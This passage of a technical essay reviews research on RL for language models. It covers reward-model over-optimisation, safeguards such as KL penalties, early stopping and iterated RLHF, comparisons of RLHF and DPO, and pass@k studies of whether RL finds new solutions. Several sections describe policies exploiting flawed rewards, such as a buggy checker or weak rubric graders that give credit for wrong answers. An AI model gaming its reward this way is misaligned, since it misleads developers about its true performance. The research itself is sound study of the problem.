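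RL is slow to learn from answers the model rarely produces, which also limits the harm from a flawed reward. In 100,000 attempts, the imaginary model has less than a 10% chance of writing 000 even once, and until it does, the bug has no effect on training. Anything that helps RL find rare successes also helps it find rare faults. MaxRL, for example, would give a lone wrong answer that passed the test the same extra weight as a lone correct one. A weak optimiser may therefore miss most of the possible improvement but also most of the reward's faults, and strengthening it increases both the possible gain and the harm a wrong reward can do.

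Larger models did not exploit the reward faster than smaller ones in these experiments. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, with almost the same gap between measured and true reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of wrong credits rose by about 25 points in models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward deliberately, which theirs were not.

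### Safeguards and what they give up

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. For the check with the bug, the formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives:

| β | Measured reward | Probability of 408 | Probability of 000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 59% | 0.9% |
| 0.15 | 0.96 | 83% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.002% | Almost 100% |

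The measured reward rises all the way down the table, but the probability of the right answer peaks at about 83%. The penalty works here because the starting model is more likely to write the right answer, 408, than 000, which exploits the bug. Always writing 408 gives a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, whereas always writing 000 gives 13.8. If the starting model had written 408 only once in a million attempts, the penalty would have been the same for both, and no β would have favoured the right answer. The penalty therefore discourages unfamiliar good answers as well as unfamiliar bad ones, and going beyond familiar answers is much of the reason for using RL.

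Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than early stopping. At a given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this result could depend on their settings.

To stop early, a developer has to know when the true reward has peaked, and the training reward doesn't show this. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak checker, performance on HealthBench, a separate test, peaked at update 200. By update 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain, while the training reward was still near its maximum. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge: they give the policy the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood stopped rising within 100 updates of the true peak, which is helpful but imprecise when the peak comes so early. Stopping early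 also gives up any further gains that a better reward could have produced. With a stronger checker, the same model was still improving at the end of training.

Developers can instead collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that its training data covers those answers. If a and b stay constant, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing a distance d into k rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final true reward. In the numerical example for RL, two rounds would raise the reward at d = 10 from 0.79 to 3.56.

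That prediction is probably too optimistic. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small model and a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. The best results came from keeping all the old labels and restarting each round from the SFT model, though restarting discards what the policy has learned. Policies that continued from the previous round kept their progress but also their faults, and the badly over-optimised ones did not recover.

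A stronger checker addresses the problem more directly. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, which costs substantially more to run, the share of wrong credits on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21%. But a stronger checker cannot enforce criteria missing from the rubric, and judges who saw no rubric still preferred the answers the model gave before RL. Training had made the answers more complete, as the rubrics required, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

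Checking only some of the answers thoroughly takes less work. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward for a random share of answers with the gold reward, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated them. They adjusted the penalty so that its average stayed the same whatever share they checked. Checking 20% of answers produced a policy that beat the SFT model in 71% of comparisons, against 67% with no checks. Checking 2% with penalties ten times as large brought almost no improvement, partly because a few heavily penalised answers dominated the updates. Even the 20% version needed about 61,000 gold scores in one small run, and each had to come from a judge able to recognise what the reward model had missed.

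## Is judging an answer easier to learn than producing one?

When RLHF and DPO start from the same human rankings, the reward model in RLHF cannot add information about what the judges want. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. The answers that the policy samples during RL add no such information either, because the reward model scores them, not a person. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons by universities, companies and open-source developers in which training on a reward model's scores beat fitting the policy directly to the rankings.

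A learner that acts for itself can see its own mistakes and learn to recover from them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because a language model cannot delete a token. A reasoning model can write that it has gone wrong and try again, but the summaries in their experiments were at most 53 tokens long, which left little room for that.

### When the two methods must agree

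Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions RLHF and direct fitting produce the same policy. The proof uses the fact that any policy can double as a reward model, by scoring an answer with its log-probability:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Let R(Π) be the set of all scoring functions that the policies in Π provide in this way. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the functions in R(Π), that both kinds of training find the true optimum, and that RL has an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. If $\hat r$ is the reward model that best fits the rankings, then

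$$\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\; \sum_i \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w^i \mid x^i) - \log\pi(y_l^i \mid x^i)\big)$$

with the entropy H in natural logarithms. The left side is RLHF and the right side is direct fitting without a reference policy.

The proof has two steps. First, both methods fit the same rankings with the same set of scoring functions, so the best reward model is the log-probability of the best directly fitted policy. Second, RL with an entropy bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which recovers that policy. For example, if judges prefer 408 to 418 88% of the time, the reward model scores 408 higher by 2, and RL makes 408 $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as 418. Direct fitting gives the same ratio, because the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an 88% preference when one answer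 is 7.4 times as likely as the other.

A second theorem shows that RLHF with a KL penalty gives the same policy as DPO if the model can represent the best of all possible policies. Both results hold regardless of how many rankings there are or which answers they cover. If RLHF still does better in practice, at least one of the assumptions must fail.

### The same rankings, different results

Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then trained it with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on these comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model.

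In place of PPO they used online DPO, so that both methods would have the same loss and settings. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones for 600 posts. The models won the following percentages of comparisons, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
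|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| SFT, then two passes of DPO | 52.2 | Not reported |
| SFT, then online DPO | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then online DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points on both models, with the same number of updates. Running online DPO after ordinary DPO also improved the smaller model more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. To check that the policies were not just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, Swamy and colleagues measured how well each policy fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Online DPO improved this measure too.

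The comparison does not equalise computation, because each round of online DPO required about 2.3 million sampled summaries. This version of online DPO is also a very limited form of RL. The policy generated all its summaries in one batch before the update began, so the data did not change during training. The experiments therefore show the benefit of having a learned judge rank the model's own answers, but they avoid most of the instability of ordinary RL.

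*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO improved greatly when developers collected new preference pairs from the updated model between rounds. It also cites one in which this intermediate method could outperform DPO on fully on-policy data. Much of RLHF's advantage may therefore be available without sampling new answers at every update.

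### Do the model's own answers explain the difference?

On a rival account, training on the policy's own answers is valuable in itself. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared it with training on fixed data, using IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss. They used four sets of human preferences, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and measured quality with a separate "gold" preference model, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments on over-optimisation. Training on the policy's own answers generally gave better results at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and reached a higher peak on all four sets, even though they tried many settings for the fixed data and only one for the policy's own answers.

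Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the difference. Neither the wider variety of the policy's own answers nor the quality of the answers in the fixed data convincingly explained it. The difference also persisted with larger policies and with a loss closer to SFT. Building the fixed data from answers similar to those of the starting policy did help.

They also found that policies trained on fixed data were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but wrote worse answers. This can happen because DPO and IPO depend only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1% for the right answer, 408, and 3% for a wrong answer, 418, and training changes these to 0.5% and 0.1%. The model now ranks the pair correctly, but it writes the right answer half as often as before. The probability that both answers lost has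 gone to answers outside the pair, and finding out which ones would require sampling from the policy.

Swamy and colleagues object that this account lacks a mechanism. All the information in the reward model comes from the fixed data and the shared starting model, and one could in principle compute its optimal policy without drawing any samples. They also analyse a special case of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as preferred and an answer from the model being trained as rejected. They show that with a linear loss, the contribution of the model's own answers to the gradient averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline's does in REINFORCE, leaving only the SFT update.

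But the information argument only limits what any method could learn from the rankings, and a particular method may learn less. DPO training doesn't reveal where the policy has put the rest of the probability, even if an ideal learner could work it out. The SPIN result shows that unjudged samples are useless, but judged samples could still be useful.

### Other explanations and their tests

DPO may also be worse at keeping the policy close to its reference. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own answers, so a method that never samples them can control the penalty only if the fixed data cover everything the policy might write. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. In later work, Swamy and colleagues accept that this explains part of the gap, but not all of it, because adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO does not completely close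 the gap, and SimPO, which has no such penalty, performs well. Their own experiments also used the same form of regularisation for both methods.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that direct fitting is a harder optimisation problem, with more poor solutions in which training can get stuck. But it compared DPO with PPO, whereas Swamy and colleagues found a difference even when they kept the loss the same. A subtler version of the explanation is that redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, as extra numbers do in a Sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This rules out a large benefit from adding more redundant examples, though the first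 93,000 prompts may already have supplied most of the benefit.

Swamy and colleagues conclude that online DPO's advantage does not come from reward models making better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies, so the researchers built a narrower set from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. DPO on this set reached 56.8%, online DPO from the fine-tuned model reached 58.8%, and online DPO after DPO reached 65.2%, still more than 8 points above DPO alone.

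The same figures also fit Tang's account. When the fixed data came from the starting policy, the advantage of online DPO from that policy shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The large gain came when the policy had changed and was trained on its new answers. GPT-4o both labelled this set and judged the results, so we cannot compare these figures directly with those for human labels. They do not favour either explanation.

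*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2024) implies that reward models may also generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, and that they are also better on familiar ones. On held-out human comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, where guessing would give 0.5. A policy fitted without a reference had 0.567, and a DPO policy had 0.526. The DPO figure could partly reflect low confidence, since the loss multiplies its scores by a small β. However, the reward model was also best at picking summaries from up to 25 samples, which depends only on the order of the scores. Reward models therefore do generalise better, but this doesn't explain why they learn more than a policy from the same comparisons.

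### A smaller set of policies to search

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging an answer often requires learning a simpler function than producing one. They call this difference a generation-verification gap. For example, a completed Sudoku is easy to check but hard to produce. Many problems are like this if P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproved.

Learning to judge answers could take less data than learning to produce them directly. Suppose a learner has a map of a maze with 100 squares, and the judges prefer routes that end at a particular square, which the learner does not know. There are only 100 possible goals, so seven well-chosen comparisons could identify the right one. A policy assigns one of four directions to every square, so there are $4^{100}$, or $2^{200}$, possible policies, and singling out one could take 200 comparisons at one bit each. A learner that knows the goal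 can work out the directions from the map, which takes computation but no further comparisons.

RLHF follows the second route. If $R_{\text{sim}}$ is a set of simple reward functions, RL on a function from this set can return only a policy that is optimal for it. The search then covers

$$\Pi(R_{\text{sim}}) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \pi \text{ is optimal for some } r \in R_{\text{sim}}\} \subset \Pi$$

which in the maze leaves out every policy that sends the learner round in circles. DPO has to search all of Π. The language model's equivalent of the map is that adding a token always changes the text in a known way.

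Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would give the same result as RLHF if it searched only $\Pi(R_{\text{sim}})$ and the model could represent those policies. The only practical way they know to impose this restriction is to learn a reward model and then run RL on it.

This may seem to conflict with the first theorem, in which every policy corresponds to a reward model. But two functions can correspond exactly without being equally simple. With an entropy bonus, the scores that a policy needs for a partial answer $y_{\le t}$ are

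$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} e^{\,r(x,y')}$$

A reward model scores only finished answers. A policy has to choose even the first token based on the value of each option, which summarises the rewards of all the answers that could follow. A simple formula converts these values into the policy, but computing them from the reward requires solving the RL problem. DPO learns the values directly from the rankings, so it has to learn a harder function than a reward model does.

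The argument also depends on large networks learning simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, since nothing forces the reward model to be simple. Plenty of evidence supports this tendency, but researchers disagree about its cause. The first theorem assumes that both methods find the best fit to the available comparisons. It doesn't cover which of many good fits training will find, or how well that fit will predict new comparisons.

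### Tests of the simple judge

If summaries are easier to judge than to write, a small model should be able to judge the work of a large one. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose among summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, and the smallest did nearly as well as the largest. A larger reward model did not help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, although making the policy larger clearly improved the summaries. But choosing the best of 25 samples is only weak optimisation. Larger reward models remained more reliable under optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a small one might do worse in a long RL run.

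A stronger test is to remove the gap in difficulty between judging and producing, and see whether the advantage of online training disappears. Swamy and colleagues first did this by asking for two-word summaries, which require little planning and so should be about as simple to produce as to judge. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. DPO raised the smaller model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online DPO then raised it only to 23.2%. This last step increased the odds of winning by 8%, compared with 47% for full summaries.

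They also made judging harder by changing the reward to ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human reference summary. The reference was hidden, so judging perfectly would require its text, and anyone who had the text could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, online DPO after it scored 0.352, and a second pass of DPO scored 0.358. Higher scores were still possible, but using the learned judge did not help to reach them.

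Both results are as predicted, although other explanations are possible. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries for the fixed data to cover, which should also help DPO if its weakness is poor coverage. But the training pairs came from GPT-4o, not the policy, so online DPO should have gained more than it did if on-policy answers were valuable in themselves. The ROUGE-L result is weaker evidence, because a judge that cannot learn its task should bring little benefit under any explanation.

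The effect of data size gives the hypothesis less support. With unlimited comparisons, DPO should catch up, because the data would completely determine the policy. In the first version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons and found a roughly constant difference of 10 to 12 points. They suggest that the reward model becomes more complex as the data grow, while remaining simpler than its optimal policy, and that the full data set is still far too small for DPO to catch up. This is possible, but a constant difference could fit an explanation unrelated to data efficiency equally well.

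In his 2026 thesis, Swamy describes the benefit as a way to trade computation for data, which would be valuable if computing power continues to grow faster than the supply of human judgements. The evidence supports a generation-verification gap as one cause of RLHF's advantage on summaries, but does not rule out a separate benefit from on-policy answers. A combination seems more likely than either cause alone. A simple judge is easier to learn from few comparisons, and sampling shows where the policy still needs correction.

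### Where judging is no easier

The hypothesis predicts little advantage for RLHF over DPO when the answer is very short. In a multiple-choice question with four options, the policy can be computed directly from a judge's four scores, with no sequence of choices to plan. The hypothesis also predicts little advantage when checking an answer requires knowing it. For example, a model that can recognise a person's correct date of birth can usually state it.

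For some tasks, judging an answer may be harder than producing one. A model can easily write a confident claim about an obscure law that would take hours to check. The reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments could not check facts at all. A developer who ran RL with such a reward model would face all the difficulty of RL without the benefit of a simpler function to learn.

There may also be no scoring function that fits a group of judges' preferences. If three people rank summaries A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so both RLHF with an ordinary reward model and DPO will misrepresent the group. Swamy proposes a method that rewards each answer by the share of the policy's other answers it beats.

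The advantage should be largest where success depends on many connected choices but is simple to recognise. Swamy and colleagues expect this in long conversations, robotics and multi-step tasks for software agents, but they tested only summarisation. A verifiable reward removes the need to learn a judge.

RL can still be hard when judging an answer is much easier than producing one. A combination lock is an extreme case, because anyone can see whether it has opened, but that doesn't help a learner find the right combination. Swamy's policies started from SFT and already beat human summaries more than a quarter of the time, so their reward models had good answers to choose from. When answers are easy to judge, RL needs fewer human labels, but the policy still has to produce some good answers.

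## Does RL find solutions the starting model could not?

RL can reinforce only answers that the policy produces. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, the solutions it can reach depend on the text and demonstrations that the starting model learned to imitate. RL would then avoid the limits of human judgement but not those of human data, and the ceiling argument would be much weaker than it seems. AlphaGo Zero avoided both limits because it started from random moves, whereas a language model starts RL after pretraining on human text.

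### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers usually investigate this with pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If problem i has a pass rate of $p_i$, the expected score on n problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. A large k also gives credit for solutions that the model rarely produces.

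Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%. After RL, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen to 50%. The trained model does better with up to 68 attempts per problem, and the starting model with 69 or more.

### Starting models that catch up

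Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For most of the mathematics tests, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that another group had trained by GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The six benchmarks ranged from school-level word problems to AIME 2024, and each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts per problem.

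With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, one of the harder benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Two other RL-trained models, both especially strong on AIME 2024, scored nearly 30 points higher than their starting models at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them too as k grew.

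The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not solved. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

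The loss of coverage was smaller in a more controlled experiment. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems. On 821 new problems of the same kind, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 moved from 69.1% to between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six algorithms raised pass@256 slightly. Coverage fell clearly only when they trained for longer, as their results for GRPO show:

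| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Loss of variety explains part of the fall in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 during training also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve the starting model's variety.

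They also measured how probable the trained model's answers to two AIME problems were under the starting model, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens of a text are on average. The perplexities were similar to those of the starting model's more typical answers. But a decisive step can be very improbable and still barely change the average. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a token that was certain.

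DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written solutions of a stronger teacher, DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its starting model at every k. An RL-trained version of that starting model eventually fell behind the original as k increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a teacher can add reasoning patterns but that current RL methods do not. But DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its skill through RL, so some of what the small model learned by imitation may have come from RL on a much larger model.

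### Right answers for wrong reasons

Wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer, so a high pass@k does not prove that a model can solve a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and random guessing would score 64% at k = 1,024. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that coverage should require correct reasoning as well as a correct answer. They found that this stricter standard can change how a starting model compares with its trained version.

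Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers by reading the successful attempts at the hardest problems each model solved. On school-level word problems, the starting model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the starting model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems each model solved, the starting model had a sound argument for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing may inflate some of the mathematics scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

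### Small improvements that multiply

A model may be able to do every step of a problem and still almost never solve it. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, independently of the others, its pass rate is $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. Raising the success rate of each step to 70% raises the pass rate to 17%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether RL can make hard problems solvable in this way. They built tasks in unfamiliar notation from four algebraic systems, including a simplified cipher machine and the moves of a Rubik's cube. They used RL to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 12,800 problems that each involved only one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that combined two to five.

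Of the test problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a pass rate of at least 12.5% after training. The average pass rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. After training, the success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. A model with a pass rate of 0.24% has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. So the starting models could probably have solved some of the newly solvable problems with more attempts. But 128 failures make a pass rate above 2.3% unlikely, so a rise to 60% is large whether or not the starting model could ever have solved the problem.

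Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because they define capability as what a model can solve in a practical number of attempts. They accept that RL may have added no new knowledge. They therefore agree with Yue and colleagues about the individual steps, but disagree about whether combining those steps counts as a new capability. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered, while the Qwen models lost much less.

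### A few solutions from a teacher

A model learns little from ordinary RL on problems just beyond its ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to extend that ability with a small amount of help. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, and ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

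Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points on average, with individual changes ranging from −18.2 to +24.4 points. Cai and colleagues counted 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts. Of these, 226 became solvable, but 38 other problems that had been solvable no longer were, which left 350 unsolved.

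The experiment does not show what RL can do alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. Fine-tuning the models on those solutions without RL would have helped to separate the effect of the solutions from that of RL. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, already a reasoning model, solved none of AIME 2024 on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. Something in the set-up may have lowered the scores, so part of the gain could come from adapting to the set-up. The counts are also inconsistent, since one model's benchmark scores imply about 53 unsolved problems but the count lists 86.

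### Wider on one task, narrower on another

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged RL can widen coverage without this kind of teaching, mostly on tasks where the starting model covers little. That seems to contradict the decline over 450 updates in Yue's experiment. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both outcomes in the same trained models.

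They ran 200 updates of GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They then drew 1,024 answers to each test problem. The tests included BoxNet, a puzzle from a collection called Reasoning Gym that Qwen's starting model rarely solved:

| Model and test | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@1024 before RL | Pass@1024 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
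| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3% | 82.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4% | 27.8% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 20.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

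Pass@1024 fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons but rose on BoxNet for both models. Qwen's lead over its starting model on BoxNet grew with the number of attempts, from about 9 points at k = 64 to 17 at k = 1,024, rather than shrinking towards a crossover. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to the training data, Qwen's pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67.0%.

The AIME results are less reliable than they look. Each year's test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. After RL, Qwen failed to solve two AIME 2024 problems that the starting model had solved, one in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. It solved two AIME 2025 problems that the starting model had not, one 24 times and the other once. A model with a pass rate of 1 in 1,024 has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so another round of sampling could easily reverse three of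 these four changes, all but the one with 24 correct answers.

Some of the programming results are much clearer. On one problem about adding up differences between numbers, the starting model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and programming, all 1,024 attempts ran out of time. One of the starting model's correct programs was fast enough because it sorted the numbers first. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the trained model succeeded 74 times and the starting model never did. Of the benchmark's 377 problems, the trained model solved 12 that the starting model did not and failed 22 that the starting model had solved, but pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. Most of that improvement must have come from problems that both models could solve.

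### Old strategies in new proportions

To see how these gains and losses arise, Cheng and colleagues compared the methods in the answers as well as the scores. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before mathematics RL, and another 16 after it. A language model grouped the answers by their main strategy, or route, ignoring differences in notation and arithmetic mistakes, and a second language model checked the groups. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a route that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, for example, all 16 of the starting model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's programs used a faster binary search.

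Sixteen answers are too few to show that the starting model could not produce a route. A route it used 5% of the time would be absent from 44% of such samples. A second set of 16 answers from the starting model would also contain some routes that the first lacked, and their share is the baseline for the 12.7%.

Cheng and colleagues explain the changes with a model in which the policy first chooses a strategy z and then writes an answer y:

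$$\pi(z,y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x,z)$$

RL raises the probability of strategies that work on the training problems, and the change carries over to a new problem according to how similar the network's features are for the two. Let S be the set of strategies that receive the most support from training in this way. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the KL penalty is very small, the trained policy for a new problem is

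$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z'\in S}\pi_0(z' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } z \in S$$

and zero for every other strategy. Training discards the strategies outside S and keeps the rest in their old proportions.

Suppose a starting model uses strategies A, B and C on a new problem with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and only C works. If training eliminates A and keeps B and C in the same ratio, the probability of C rises to 10%, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%. If training keeps only A and B, the model loses C and can no longer solve the problem. Training can therefore widen or narrow coverage without adding a new strategy.

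The example also shows why pass@k can rise or fall as average accuracy improves. Pass@k is most sensitive to problems with pass rates around 1/k, where losing or amplifying a rare strategy decides whether the problem counts as solved. This agrees with the coverage theory for Best-of-N sampling. But the example assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows that coverage can widen without new ones, not that RL never creates them.

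The same mechanism could cause forgetting, the loss of skills outside the training tasks. RL on mathematics problems improved Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 29.4% to 35.3%. But its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%, and its score for using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case, Qwen made the correct tool call but then simulated further interaction and repeated calls, which made the answer wrong. Gemma's score on the same tool test rose from 43.3% to 52.6% after training on the same problems.

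SFT caused more forgetting than RL. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. Qwen's AIME 2024 score rose to 63.0%, compared with 33.1% after RL in the same evaluation, but its LiveCodeBench score fell to 18.8% and its instruction-following score to 22.0%. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on ten. In the strategy model, SFT keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, whereas RL can keep every strategy that works on the training problems. Some of the losses probably come more from answers in the wrong format than from lost knowledge. Both fine-tuned models scored 0% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing in the right format would get about half right.

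### Telling a rare solution from a missing one

A language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so we can only say that it fails to find a solution within a given number of attempts. If N independent attempts all fail, the pass rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.29% for 1,024. As Yue and colleagues point out, even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct solution. A crossover is therefore evidence about what a model can practically do if it occurs at k = 128, but not if it occurs at an astronomical k.

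Pass@k is also a poor guide to whether RL found solutions the starting model could not. It may rise only because RL made a rare solution common, as in the strategy model. As the lamp problem shows, it may also fall when RL has found new solutions to some problems but made the model worse at others. Researchers could test this better on problems where they can calculate the starting model's pass rate instead of estimating it from a limited number of attempts.

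Wang's algebra tasks could serve this purpose if they were longer. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time, independently, would solve a 20-step problem about once in 29 billion attempts. If RL on short problems raised its success on each step to 95%, it would solve 36% of the long ones. Achieving this without help from a teacher would show that RL can reach solutions that no practical amount of sampling from the starting model would find. Researchers would have to confirm that the success rates multiply over 20 steps, since small departures from independence could greatly change these figures.

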